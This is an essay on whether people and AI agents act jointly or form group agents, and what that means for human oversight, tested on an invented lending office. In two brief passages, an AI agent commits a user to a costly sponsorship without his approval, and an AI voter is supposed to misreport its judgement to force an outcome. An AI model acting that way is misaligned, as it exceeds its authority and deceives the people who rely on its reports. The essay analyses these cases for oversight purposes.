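# Joint Agency and Group Agency in Human–AI Collaboration, and What They Mean for Human Oversight

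## Tool, partner or member of a group: the terms and a case to test

Human–AI collaboration is work that people and artificial intelligence systems do together, such as writing software or deciding who gets a loan. Joint agency and group agency are ideas from the philosophy of action, which studies what it is to do something on purpose. In joint agency, two or more parties do something together and each remains an agent in its own right. In group agency, an organised group such as a company has beliefs and goals of its own and acts on them. Philosophers developed both ideas with human beings in mind, but the ideas now bear on AI because many AI systems plan, use other software and complete tasks as well as answer questions, often with a person checking the result at the end.

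Much of the practical interest lies in human oversight, which means people monitoring an AI system's behaviour, with the power to correct, override or stop it. Whether anyone has that power depends partly on technical matters, such as whether a stop button exists and works, and partly on the person's role in the work. Someone using a spreadsheet can close it, someone working with a colleague has to talk to the colleague, and someone who works in a large organisation may find that no single person can stop the work.

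### What counts as an agent

An agent is a system that represents its surroundings, has goals, and acts to bring the two into line. Quite simple things pass this test, so it usually helps more to ask how much agency a system has, and of what kind. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, take that approach. Joyce Chai is a computer scientist and Peter Railton a philosopher, both at the University of Michigan, and their working paper (which they updated in July 2026) lists seven capacities that a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

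1. Representation: picking up features of the environment, of the system's own state and of the behaviours open to it.
2. Goal-directedness: having or acquiring goals, and spending resources such as energy or computation on them.
3. Expectation: estimating how well each available behaviour would serve those goals.
4. Decision-making: choosing a behaviour and starting it, on the strength of those estimates or by some other criterion.
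5. Planning and self-monitoring: putting together a sequence of actions over time and carrying it out.
6. Learning: noticing when results differ from expectations, and revising the expectations.
7. Autonomy: exercising the other six more or less without outside control or intervention.

Each system has what Chai and Railton call an agential profile. A motion-sensitive light switch responds to a stimulus and has almost no profile. A sponge larva has a low one. It cannot plan, but it swims toward light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. A robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks the dust level has roughly the same profile. A program that recognises handwritten digits is not an agent, since it only sorts and predicts. By the same reasoning, a conventional credit-scoring formula, which turns an applicant's history into a number, is not an agent either.

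Current AI agents score much higher, though unevenly. Chai and Railton give the example of an agent that buys a cinema ticket without step-by-step instructions. It looks up the showings, reads reviews and considers what the user has liked before. The agent represents, plans and decides, but the user asked for the ticket. People still set most of the goals of AI agents, and the agents are free to work out sub-goals and means.

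Autonomy is the capacity that matters most for oversight, because the more autonomous a system is, the less a person controls it from moment to moment. Chai and Railton accept this loss of control for some uses. A driverless car must brake before anyone could consult a human controller, so a car without autonomy would be less safe. That argument is much weaker where the work can wait. Nobody needs a mortgage decision in half a second, so a lender that gives its system as much autonomy as a driverless car gains speed or lower costs rather than safety.

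### Three descriptions of working with an AI system

The most familiar description is that the person uses the AI system as a tool. The goal is the person's, the system is a means to it, and the person is the one who acts, just as the carpenter, not the saw, makes the table. A tool can still be an agent in the thin sense above, as the robotic vacuum cleaner is. So showing that an AI system is an agent does not show that it is anyone's partner.

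On another description, the person and the system act jointly. In joint action, two or more agents do something together while each remains an agent in its own right, as when two neighbours carry a sofa up a staircase. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* includes an example from the philosopher John Searle. People scattered about a park all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. In a second version, the same people make the same movements as dancers in an outdoor performance. Only the dancers are acting together. Philosophers use the term "shared intention" for whatever makes a joint action more than separate actions that happen to fit together. They disagree about what it consists of, and Michael Bratman's influential account builds it from each person's own intentions and plans. Searle's example suggests that a log of who did what, and in which order, will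 probably not be enough to establish whether a person and an AI system are acting jointly.

The remaining description treats the person and the system as members of one group agent, an organised group that has beliefs and goals of its own and acts on them. A company is an everyday example. It can outlive all its members and hold property that belongs to none of them. Chai and Railton point out that the authorities can also fine it or break it up as a unit.

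Philip Pettit and David Schweikard distinguished joint action from group agency in their 2006 paper *Joint Actions and Group Agents*. People can act jointly for any purpose, but they form a group agent only when they act together to create a single centre of belief, goal and action that is about as consistent as we expect any agent to be. The neighbours with the sofa don't create such a centre, so no third party with its own beliefs or goals remains once the sofa is upstairs. A company's directors do create one, and what the company decided in March constrains what it can sensibly decide in June, even if half the board has changed. Christian List and Pettit later set out conditions that a group must meet to count as an agent.

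Another difference is that someone who takes part in a joint action is arguably committed to the whole undertaking, not just their own part, while a member of a group agent need not be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a graduate student whose physics research the United States funds in order to win the space race. The student belongs to the country and helps it toward its goal, but cares only about a career and a mortgage. A group agent can function well with such members, but they may not make good overseers, because someone who doesn't care about the goal has less reason to notice when the work stops serving it.

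More than one of these descriptions can apply at once. Two employees may act jointly, use an AI system as a tool, and belong to a company that is a group agent. In most workplaces the group agent existed long before any AI system was introduced, and the question is whether the system has become a member of it or is part of its equipment.

### From doing the work to reviewing it

The choice of description matters more as people do less of the work themselves, and in software, at least, that change is happening quickly. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, cites the share prospectus of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. According to the prospectus, Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and Anthropic's engineers increasingly "direct and review" instead of writing code line by line.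 The prospectus does not define a contribution, which could be a single line or a whole set of changes. It also does not give the share of Claude's code that goes into use without a human edit, which would be the most useful figure for judging oversight.

Anthropic has also graded its own research and development by how much of it AI does. The scale runs from no AI involvement, through assistance, collaboration and AI-led work, to full autonomy. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Claude led about 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. None of the measured work was fully autonomous. Although the scale's middle level is called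 collaboration, the scale measures how much of the work AI does. It does not test for a shared intention, so it cannot show that anyone is acting jointly with Claude.

"Supervises" can mean a great deal of oversight or very little. IT之家 also gives figures for how Anthropic monitors its AI agents. In August, automated monitors checked more than a billion actions before they happened and blocked about 0.002% of them. Other monitors review finished work and flag around 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to a person. The people who receive those transcripts do oversee some of the work, but what they see depends almost entirely on what the monitors select.

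An earlier figure is harder to interpret. Anthropic found that between August and December 2025, the average number of times its staff intervened in a session with Claude's coding tool fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The engineers may have stepped in less because there was less to correct, because they had stopped looking so closely, or both. The average doesn't show which, and most workplaces that adopt AI agents will face the same ambiguity without Anthropic's data.

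### The lending office

In this invented case, two loan officers, Ana and Ben, work with an AI agent. For each application, the agent gathers the documents, drafts an assessment and gives a verdict. The office handles 200 applications a day, and an officer signs each decision.

If Ana and Ben split the files evenly and do nothing else for eight hours, each application gets 4.8 minutes. That is probably enough time to read the draft and look at a document or two, but far too little to redo the assessment. Mistakes also take longer to discover than in software, where a faulty program may fail its tests within the hour. The office learns that a loan was bad when the borrower stops paying, perhaps years later, and its records may never show that rejecting a good applicant was a mistake.

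The agent scores fairly high on Chai and Railton's list. It builds a representation of the applicant's finances, works toward a goal that people gave it, plans which documents to fetch and selects a verdict. It has considerable autonomy until signature, when that autonomy formally ends. How much it learns depends on whether anyone feeds the repayment results back to it.

If the agent is a tool, the lender and its officers set the goal, Ana can put the agent aside whenever she likes, and a decision she signs is hers just as if she had used a calculator. A signature line suggests this description, and it is the most comfortable one for the lender. But Ana signs about a hundred decisions a day on matters she has not investigated.

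Suppose instead that Ana and the agent assess applications jointly. Ana then no longer decides alone what they do, because each party to a shared activity has some say in it. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert also holds that nobody may withdraw from a joint undertaking unless the others agree. Many philosophers find that too strong, and it would be incompatible with oversight, because Ana has to be able to stop the agent without its consent. So if they are acting jointly, Ana must have more authority than the agent. That is possible, since a surgeon and an assistant operate together even though the surgeon gives the orders. Ana and the agent would each have a part in the outcome, but it is far from obvious what it would mean for the agent to be accountable for its part.

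Or suppose that Ana, Ben and the agent together make up one group agent, the lending office. The goal is now the office's, and Ana may or may not share it. She can refuse to sign a particular file, but if she thinks the agent is misjudging a whole class of applicants, she needs the office to change its procedure, which her authority to sign doesn't let her do. An applicant with a complaint would expect an answer first from the office, and only then from the officer who signed.

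If the lender calls the agent a tool when the officers in fact go along with whatever it recommends, the lender will claim oversight that nobody is exercising. If it calls the agent a colleague when the agent is only a tool, the people who chose it and set its goal will have an undeserved excuse. An officer's signature doesn't show which description is correct, because an officer would sign under all of them.

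### Other terms

- A mixed group is a group whose members include both people and AI systems. The lending office is one if the AI agent counts as a member.
- The sense of agency is the feeling of being the source of an action and its results.
- Augmentation and diminution of agency are the enlarging and the shrinking of what a person can do, decide and understand as their own doing.
- Alienation is the feeling of disconnection from one's own activity because it no longer follows from what one values.
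- Automation complacency is insufficient checking of an automated system because it has usually been right. Ben skims his eightieth file because the first seventy-nine were fine.
- Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion over other evidence, even when the suggestion is wrong. Ana has a payslip in front of her that contradicts the verdict, and she signs anyway.
- Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's scrutiny when a system asks again and again for approval of its actions.
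- Meaningful human control is control in which the system responds to relevant human reasons and its results trace back to a person who understands and answers for them.

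## How to test whether a person and an AI system act jointly

Ana's signature can't show whether the AI agent is her tool or her partner, so the lender needs a test for joint action. Philosophers have proposed several, which differ widely in how much they require. Whether Ana and the agent count as acting jointly therefore depends on the choice of test about as much as on any fact about the agent.

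### Bratman's conditions

Michael Bratman starts from what a shared intention does for the people who have it. It coordinates their actions and their planning, and gives them a framework for bargaining, according to *Bratman on Shared Intentional Action*, a page of university course notes from Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science. Two people who share an intention to cook dinner may argue about the menu, but they take it as settled that they are cooking together.

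The philosopher Ludwig, in *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, condenses the account in Bratman's 2014 book. Two people share an intention to do something if they meet four conditions:

1. Intention: each intends that they do it, by way of both their intentions, by responding to each other, and through subplans that mesh.
2. Belief: each believes that they will succeed in this way if both keep their intentions, and that each intention depends on the other to persist.
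3. Interdependence: the intentions really do depend on each other in that way.
4. Common knowledge: all this is out in the open, so that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

A person and an AI system act jointly if their shared intention leads to the result through mutual responsiveness, meaning that each keeps adjusting to the other to achieve their joint aim.

Subplans mesh when all of them could succeed together. Ludwig shows why this matters with an example of two gangsters, each under orders to kidnap the other and take him to New York. Each intends that they go to New York together, and each knows what the other intends. They still don't share an intention to go, because each man's plan can succeed only if the other's fails.

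In the lending office, the joint activity would be reaching a sound decision on an application. Ana probably intends that she and the agent do this, at least early in the day. By the eightieth file she may intend only to clear the queue, in which case she herself fails the intention condition. The agent has the goal of assessing the application, but it is much less clear that its plan includes Ana's judgement. The office could test this by giving the agent a way to complete a file without her review. If the agent does so, her judgement was never part of its plan. If it waits for her, the result is less conclusive, because it may simply be obeying a rule to wait.

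Meshing is easier to check. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed on his behalf to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. It was pursuing his goal by means he couldn't afford. Ana and her agent might clash if she accepts an accountant's letter from self-employed applicants and the agent refuses anyone without a payslip. Bratman's test is whether they would repair the clash, since plans that fit by luck don't count. The agent does fairly well on this test if it reworks the assessment when Ana tells it to wait for the letter, but she has to notice the clash first.

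The belief and interdependence conditions are doubtful. Ana could not get through a hundred files without the agent, and the agent stops work on a file if she cancels it. But the agent would assess the same files if Ben signed them, or if nobody did. Common knowledge is also doubtful. Ana knows that the agent drafts for her, and the agent's instructions mention an officer, but the agent can't tell whether she read the draft or only signed it.

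Mutual responsiveness leaves the clearest traces, in the form of questions, corrections and revised drafts. At 4.8 minutes a file, there is time for perhaps one exchange, and most files probably involve none. Even a lack of exchanges doesn't quite rule out joint action. Ludwig mentions saboteurs who agree not to contact one another during a mission but still carry it out together.

Yao concludes that current AI systems do not act jointly with people, because they form no we-intentions, hold no normative commitments and cannot take part in common knowledge. Instead, they create a "functional illusion" of shared activity, which leads users to trust them more and check them less. This illusion is a real danger, but Yao's only support for denying that AI systems have these capacities is a 2004 paper, which long predates the systems in question.

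Two parties who fail Bratman's conditions may still share an intention. Bratman first offered the conditions as necessary, but since 1997 he has claimed only that they are sufficient. He also restricts his theory to small groups in which nobody has authority over anybody else, and Ana has authority over the agent. Ludwig goes further and argues that the belief, interdependence and common knowledge conditions are dispensable. People can attempt something together while doubting that it will work, and if it works, they did it together. If Ludwig is right, whether Ana and the agent act jointly depends almost entirely on whether the agent can have the required intention.

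### Whether a language model can intend anything

The obvious place to look is the language model at the core of the agent, a system trained to predict and generate text. In AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#26 Iwan Williams*, the philosopher Iwan Williams discusses his paper on whether such models contain anything like intentions. He uses five marks of human intentions:

- Directive function: an intention steers behaviour toward a goal, whereas a belief tracks how things already are.
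- Distality: it can concern next summer as well as the next second.
- Abstraction: it can be as vague as getting a well-paid job or as exact as a dance step.
- Commitment: it settles the choice between competing desires, and it stays settled unless there is good reason to reopen the question.
- Planning: it prompts further intentions about means and rules out plans that conflict with it.

Williams compares these marks with two discoveries about what happens inside language models. One is the function vector, a pattern of activity that stands for a task. For example, a model given "rich, poor, young, old" and then "up" produces the opposite, "down". Eric Todd and colleagues isolated the pattern behind this. When they inserted it while a model was processing the single word "common", the model produced "rare".

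The other discovery comes from Anthropic's 2025 research on how Claude writes rhymes. The researchers gave Claude a line of verse about a man who sees a carrot and has to grab it. A feature for the word "rabbit" was active before Claude wrote any of the second line. This feature raised the chance that the line would end in "rabbit" and shaped the words leading up to the rhyme.

Williams considers the result mixed. He finds a fairly strong case for planning, and for some range of distality and abstraction, although the end of a line of verse is only a short way ahead. Directive function has some support. Commitment has the least, which is a problem for joint action in particular, because a partner's intention is useful to Ana mainly when she can rely on it to stay stable while she makes her own plans. An agent might get this stability from elsewhere, such as a written plan that it consults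 at each step, much as a forgetful person relies on a diary. It is a further question whether a plan in a file is the agent's own commitment.

Other researchers disagree about how much the internal evidence can establish. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet key conditions from several philosophical theories of representation. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues against concluding that a model has an intention just because it has an internal state that plays the role of one. As the title suggests, the paper calls for evidence about behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, a 2026 conference paper, combines internal and behavioural evidence. Its researchers had an agent find its way across a grid and compared its moves with the best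 possible ones. The agent's performance varied with the difficulty of the grid and held up when they altered the grid without making it harder. Even so, they write that there is no established method for attributing goals to such agents.

None of this work involves a partner. A model that plans a rhyme or crosses a grid has, at most, an intention about what it will do itself, whereas Bratman's condition requires an intention that *we* do something, partly by way of *your* intention. There is reasonable evidence that language models have states that work somewhat like individual intentions, but these experiments provide no evidence about shared intentions.

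### Gilbert's joint commitment

In Margaret Gilbert's example, Jack and Sue are out walking together, and Jack goes so fast that Sue can't keep up. Sue is entitled to rebuke him, but a stranger on the same path would not be. Gilbert concludes from this that people who act together are under a joint commitment, and that each owes it to the others to do their part. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the commitment begins only when everyone has expressed readiness for it, and it ends only when everyone agrees to end it.

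Ana can tell the agent off, but to rebuke someone in Gilbert's sense is to claim something that they owe. When Ana tells the agent that it has misread a payslip, she seems to be correcting it, much as she would correct a form. If the agent told her that she had signed six files without opening the documents, the message could be very useful, but it is hard to believe that she would owe the agent an apology. She would owe Ben one if they had agreed to split the files and she went home at noon. If she shut the agent down halfway through an assessment without asking its permission, the applicant would have grounds to complain, but the agent would not.

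So Ana and the agent fail Gilbert's test, which is good for oversight. Some philosophers keep the idea of commitment but let one party withdraw without the other's agreement. Even this version doesn't explain how anyone could owe an AI system anything.

Bratman thinks the test is too strict even for human beings. Two raiders can plunder a village together, though neither can be obligated to do his share of the looting. Where partners do have obligations, Bratman traces them to a general moral principle that people should meet expectations they have deliberately created in others. Gilbert replies that she means a special, non-moral kind of obligation, and that the raiders have it too. On Bratman's explanation, Ana would owe the agent something only if it had expectations and she could wrong it by disappointing them.

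### Less demanding accounts

Young children do things together long before they could meet Bratman's conditions, so several philosophers have looked for simpler ones. Elisabeth Pacherie proposed a "lite" form of shared intention in 2013, which the course notes from Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science list among theories that derive shared intention from team reasoning. Someone who reasons as a member of a team asks what would be best for *us*, rather than what is best for *me* given what the others will do. Each member then intends to do their part. Ana can reason like this about the office. The agent can calculate what would be best for the office if someone has given it that goal, and it may have no interests of its own to set aside. A sceptic would question whether such a calculation amounts to reasoning *as a member*.

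In *The AI-Stance*, the philosophers Strasser and Wilby defend minimal joint action, in which the human and the machine must meet different conditions. They distinguish choosing means to a given end from evaluating the end itself. A machine may choose means so well that the human can defer to it completely, yet be "completely silent" on ends. That roughly describes the lending agent, so Ana and the agent pass this test. But the line between means and ends is less firm than it looks. People told the agent to limit bad loans. If it adopts the sub-goal of avoiding applicants with gaps in their employment, it has chosen a means but also changed whom the office lends to.

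Another approach is to sort cases into types. One taxonomy of human–machine interaction sorts them mainly by whether the person and the machine share a goal and whether people foresaw everything the machine might do. It adds a separate type for conscious beings.

| Type | What it involves | Example in the lending office |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Each pursues its own goal and allows for the other's activity | A virus scanner pauses when Ana needs the computer |
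| Collaboration | Both pursue a goal that people set, and people foresaw everything the machine can do | A form checker applies a fixed list of rules |
| Cooperation | Both pursue a goal that people set, and the machine finds some ways that nobody foresaw | The AI agent gathers documents and drafts a verdict |
| Social partnership | Conscious beings do something together, and neither treats the other purely as a means | Ana and Ben divide the day's files |

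The terminology is confusing because "cooperation" here refers to the more advanced of the two middle types. Both types count as joint action in a weak sense, but the taxonomy still classifies the machines in them as tools.

The form checker is a good test of whether these accounts are so loose that they include simple tools, since nobody would call it a partner. It counts as collaborating under the taxonomy, so learning that Ana acts "jointly" with the agent in that sense would tell the lender almost nothing. Strasser and Wilby's account excludes it because it has no autonomy and learns nothing from experience, and Pacherie's excludes it because it doesn't work out what would be best for anyone. The argument from children shows that joint action doesn't require sophisticated thoughts about other minds, but it doesn't show that an AI system has whatever simpler abilities children use instead.

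Perhaps there is no single right account. *Three strategies for shared intention* (Butterfill, 2025) argues that rival theories may each be correct about different cases, even among groups of two or three people. Part of the argument is that people can live by a theory. If Ana and Ben hold each other to Gilbert's rules, that is a reason to think that Gilbert's theory is true of them. But the argument relies on the participants having a perspective of their own. In Butterfill's example, dough has no such perspective, however well a baker predicts how it will rise. Whether an AI agent has one is part of what is in dispute, so the argument doesn't entitle the lender to pick whichever theory's test the agent passes.

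### Whether the agent can exchange reasons

Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, would reject even the minimal accounts. They start from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's idea of practical knowledge, which is knowing what you are doing and why without observing yourself. A man who sketches a robot can explain his shading, but if an AI tool drew the robot's arm, he can only say that the AI rendered it that way.

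People also lose some of this knowledge when they work with others. A sailor hauling a rope in a storm may not know the captain's plan, but can refer questions about it to the captain, who does. Zhang and Varshney argue that this kind of deference makes shared agency possible. They think an AI system can't take the captain's role, even with better simulation, because it isn't conscious and so isn't an authentic "other" who can give and receive reasons.

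The objection has some force in the lending office. Suppose an applicant asks Ana why she refused the loan. If Ben had gone through the accounts, she could send the applicant to him, and he would have to defend the decision. If the agent went through them, she can forward its explanation, but nobody has to defend it.

Strasser and Wilby would answer that biology is only one way to realise agency. I think a better reply would not depend on settling what machines are made of or whether they are conscious.

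Much of the exchange of reasons is observable. Ana can ask the agent why it recommends refusal, show that the stated reason is false, and see whether the recommendation changes. She can also change a fact that the explanation never mentioned and check that the recommendation stays the same. An agent that passes both checks is exchanging reasons with her about the loan, whatever else it lacks. Zhang and Varshney assert without argument that AI lacks consciousness, and they would treat even a perfect model of human minds as simulation, so no test result could count against their view.

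The reply doesn't restore Ana's own practical knowledge, though. The agent might correctly find that people who apply at three in the morning default more often. Even if Ana understood that statistic perfectly, she would still have no reason that she could decently give an applicant. She would have the same problem if the agent were conscious.

### The engineering test

Engineers need a test that they can apply without settling what a mind is, and many of them use joint activity theory. It applies where the parties have agreed, perhaps only implicitly, to work toward a shared goal and their actions depend on each other. Success then requires three things:

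- Common ground: the knowledge and assumptions that the parties share, including what they build up as they go.
- Mutual predictability: each can anticipate fairly accurately what the other will do.
- Directability: each can assess what the other is doing and redirect it when conditions change.

The lending office could check all of these within a week. It could test common ground by checking whether the agent knows the current lending policy and which documents Ana has already looked at. Ana could test predictability by writing down her guesses at the verdicts on twenty files before opening the drafts. She could test directability by telling the agent to ignore overtime pay for seasonal workers and seeing whether it still does so ten files later.

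In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) turned the theory into a questionnaire, the Perceived Cooperativity Scale. They wrote 15 statements based on eight traits of a good partner, taken from earlier work: observability, monitorability, communicativeness, self-assessment, reliability, directability, selectivity and coordination. Each statement opens with "I had the feeling that", and users rate it from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree). The researchers later dropped one statement that fitted poorly with the rest and that people felt less confident about answering.

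They validated the scale in three studies with 409 participants. In the first, 94 students played Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and depend on hints from their partner. Each student played with another person, with a program that follows rules drawn from human play, and with a program that had learned by playing with the rule-based one. The average ratings were 4.1 for the human, 3.7 for the rule-based program and 2.4 for the learning program. The researchers had predicted this order. In the second study, 182 people checked facts with four versions of a chatbot that differed in how well they served the user's goal. In the third, 133 drivers of electric cars rated the Tesla trip planner.

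The scale has high internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha averaged 0.93, where 1 is the maximum) and clearly separates good partners from bad ones. It is less clear whether it separates partners from tools. Attig and colleagues deliberately included the trip planner as a boundary case, describing it as a decision-support system without salient agency, and the scale was about as reliable there as elsewhere. Ratings also correlated strongly with how competent the partner seemed (0.74 on average). Some caution is also needed about the small gap between the human and the rule-based program, because the students learned which partner was human just before they filled in the questionnaire.

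A high score from Ana would therefore show that the agent is pleasant and easy to work with. That would be useful to the agent's designers, but it could not show that she and the agent share an intention. Other experiments address the separate question of whether people *feel* that they are acting jointly.

### Teammate or powerful tool

*Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (McCarthy, 2024) reviews a related dispute among designers about what to call these systems. Ben Shneiderman argues for "supertools", powerful devices that remain predictable and controllable, so that people can take responsibility for them. Advait Sarkar points out that nobody speaks of collaboration between a carpenter and a hammer. Critics answer that this camp relies on easy examples, such as cameras and satellite navigation, in which the machine does little thinking.

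Mica Endsley and Nancy Cooke, among others, defend the word "teammate". The case against it depends on how much is required of a teammate. Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass required teammates to share mental models and a common goal, put the group's needs before their own, welcome interdependence, know and fulfil their roles, and trust each other. They concluded that machines don't meet these requirements. Others suggest that teams of humans and animals are a better comparison. A dog that searches for explosives can be a useful team member without having a human mind, and people don't hold it responsible if it misses a bomb.

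McCarthy prefers to judge the performance of the whole team, and finds the teammate metaphor compelling for that purpose, partly because people have worked in teams for some 200,000 years. McCarthy also cites a 2019 study in which chemists predicted correctly about 66% of the time, machines about 72%, and machines with human guidance about 76%. A skilled person using a good tool could produce the same worthwhile gain, so the study can't settle whether "teammate" or "tool" is the right word. The long history of teamwork also has a drawback for oversight, because people are used to giving teammates the benefit of the doubt. The lender could follow design advice from supporters of the teammate metaphor, such as making the agent's plans visible, and still call the agent a tool in the procedures that set out who decides.

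### A checklist for the lending office

1. Does each party's plan include the other's contribution? Ana's does on the files she takes seriously. The agent's may not, and the office should run the trial in which it could skip her review.
2. When their plans clash, do they repair the clash? Yes, if Ana notices it.
3. Does each adjust to the other during the work? They do when Ana questions a draft and the agent revises it. On a file that she reads and signs, they don't.
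4. Do good objections change the agent's verdict? The office doesn't know until it tries some false reasons and altered facts.
5. Can Ana redirect or stop the agent without its consent? She can on a single file, but not for a whole class of applicants.
6. Does either owe the other anything? Ana doesn't seem to owe the agent anything, so this is not a joint commitment in Gilbert's sense.

On a difficult file, where Ana and the agent go back and forth, they act jointly in Strasser and Wilby's minimal sense, with Ana setting the goals. A stronger claim would need evidence of shared intention, which nobody has yet. On a routine file, they don't act jointly in any sense that would help the lender. Yao distinguishes two kinds of work. In the first, the human sets the goal and the AI chooses the means. In the second, the AI decides what to do and the human carries it out, as when lawyers filed a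 brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Ana's routine files start as the first kind but have often become the second by the time she signs.

The lender should therefore classify individual files, or even stages of a file, before it classifies the office. It should also expect the mix of joint and non-joint work to depend on how much time Ana has for each file. If she spends half an hour on each of four difficult applications, she has 3.75 minutes for each of the other 96.

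## How to test whether people and AI systems form a single group agent

Ana and the AI agent can act jointly on a difficult file without forming a group agent. *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit, 2023) describes strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. If someone asked what the same group would have done about a child on a crumbling cliff edge, there might be no answer, because the group, unlike a company, has no procedure for deciding such things. So the lender could ask whether the office's procedures settle what to do with a kind of application it has never seen, or whether that depends on who opens the file.

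### List and Pettit's conditions

The best-known conditions for group agency come from Christian List and Philip Pettit's 2011 book *Group Agency*. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes List's later work, which builds on the book, as the most systematic recent account. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, defines an agent in the familiar way, by its representations, its goals and its capacity to act on them. To function well, a group must also be rational as a whole. For the lending office, that makes four conditions:

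1. Representations: the office records judgements, such as that an applicant's income is sufficient.
2. Goals: it has a policy of making loans that borrowers can repay.
3. Action: it lends or refuses on the basis of both.
4. Rationality over time: its judgements and goals stay consistent with each other, and it revises them when the evidence changes.

A system can make mistakes and still be rational enough to count as an agent. List and Pettit's example of a simple agent is a robot that sets fallen bottles and cups upright. It may misjudge a bottle's position in bad light or knock one onto the floor, but it is still an agent because it is reliable in normal conditions.

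List thinks that some groups literally are agents, and that we have a provisional reason to believe a group is one if we can't make sense of its behaviour without treating it as an agent. Economists, for example, explain what firms do by treating them as pursuing profit, and political scientists treated the United States and the Soviet Union as strategic players in the Cold War. The argument doesn't apply to the pedestrians on a street, since treating them as a single agent would explain nothing. The members of a group agent can disagree, as long as the group's overall behaviour still makes sense as an agent's.

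### Why majority voting can make a group inconsistent

Rationality over time is the hardest of these conditions to meet, because a group can fail it even when every member is perfectly consistent. Suppose the lender gives Ana, Ben and the AI agent one vote each on borderline files. The office lends only if the applicant's income is sufficient and the documents are genuine. On one file, they judge as follows:

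| | Income sufficient? | Documents genuine? | Lend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| AI agent | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | No (2–1) |

Each member's reasoning is logical. Ben suspects a forged payslip, the agent thinks the income is too low, and either is a good reason to refuse. But majorities believe that the income is sufficient, that the documents are genuine, and that the office should refuse the loan, even though it should make the loan under its own policy. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

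The votes can be months apart. The office might decide in March that overtime counts as income, and in June that it will trust digital payslips. In September someone applies with plenty of overtime and a digital payslip, and two of the three members want to refuse. The office must then either contradict its earlier decisions or overrule its majority. Pettit (2003) argues in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* that any group that declares purposes will face this dilemma.

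Other voting rules often have the same problem. List cites formal results showing that a rational group can't, in general, determine its view on each question solely from its members' views on that question.

### A view that most members reject

One solution is a premise-based procedure, in which the members vote only on income and documents, and the policy determines the verdict. In the example, the office decides to lend, although Ben and the agent, a majority of its members, think it should refuse.

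With a third condition, the group could reach a view that all its members reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three colleagues deciding whether to take the train from an airport, which they will do if it is safe, quick and scenic enough. Each thinks the train fails a different condition, so each is against taking it. But a majority thinks it meets each condition, so they will take the train if they use a premise-based procedure, in which they vote on each condition separately. Pettit takes such cases as evidence that a group can have a mind of its own, because the verdict follows from the group's judgements on the conditions rather than from any member's own conclusion.

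The office could instead vote only on whether to lend. It would then refuse, and it would stay consistent as long as it took no view on income or documents. But it couldn't give the applicant a reason. Ben would cite the payslip and the agent would cite the income, and most of the office disagrees with each objection.

Requiring unanimity for every "yes" would also remove the contradiction here, since all three members favour lending exactly when all three accept both premises. But any member, including the AI agent, could then block any loan.

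A premise-based procedure also rewards members for misreporting what they think. Ben wants the office to refuse. If he votes "no" on income as well, the income premise fails 2–1 and the office refuses. The agent could do the same by claiming to doubt the documents. Once members vote like this, the office's recorded judgements no longer show what anyone believes, and what Ben and the agent each wanted explains its behaviour better. The lender can test the agent for this by changing only the income figure in an application. If the agent's vote on the documents changes too, it may be voting for an outcome instead of answering the question.

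### Two seats for one model

Now suppose that Ben leaves and the lender gives his seat to a second copy of the same AI model. If the two copies always agree, every vote is either unanimous or 2–1 against Ana. She still has a third of the seats, but her vote never changes the outcome, because it could do so only if the two copies disagreed.

If she agrees with the model nine times out of ten, her voting record shows her on the winning side 90% of the time, which makes her look like an effective member. A better test is to count the outcomes that would have been different if she had voted the other way, and there are none.

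Applying List and Pettit's conditions would not reveal it either. If the model is consistent about income, documents and verdicts, the office is too, and the discursive dilemma never arises. By their standard, this office is a more coherent agent than the one with Ben in it, but the coherence comes entirely from the model. A group can therefore pass every test of group agency even if its human members control nothing.

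Real copies sometimes disagree, partly because language models usually generate text with some randomness. If the copies split on a given question 5% of the time, Ana decides it on about 10 of the day's 200 files. Even with three people and two copies, the copies lose when they agree only if all three people vote against them. If each person's vote were a coin toss, that would happen once in eight votes, so the copies would get their way seven-eighths of the time with two-fifths of the seats.

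Letting the copies discuss a file first probably wouldn't make them much more independent. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) compared the majority view that AI agents reached through discussion with the answer the underlying model gave when asked directly, and found that the two usually matched. Facts also went missing during the discussions, and the group's final judgement was wrong in 19.2% of the cases that the model had judged correctly when given all the facts. More votes may not help either. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) explains that agents that share their training tend to share their mistakes, so a majority can outvote a minority that has the right answer, as the copies might outvote Ana in the lending office.

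The voting rule matters as much as the number of seats. Requiring unanimous approval would give Ana a veto, which is far more useful to her than a single vote alongside two copies of one model. She could then stop any loan the copies favoured, though she still couldn't approve an applicant they rejected.

### A test based on behaviour

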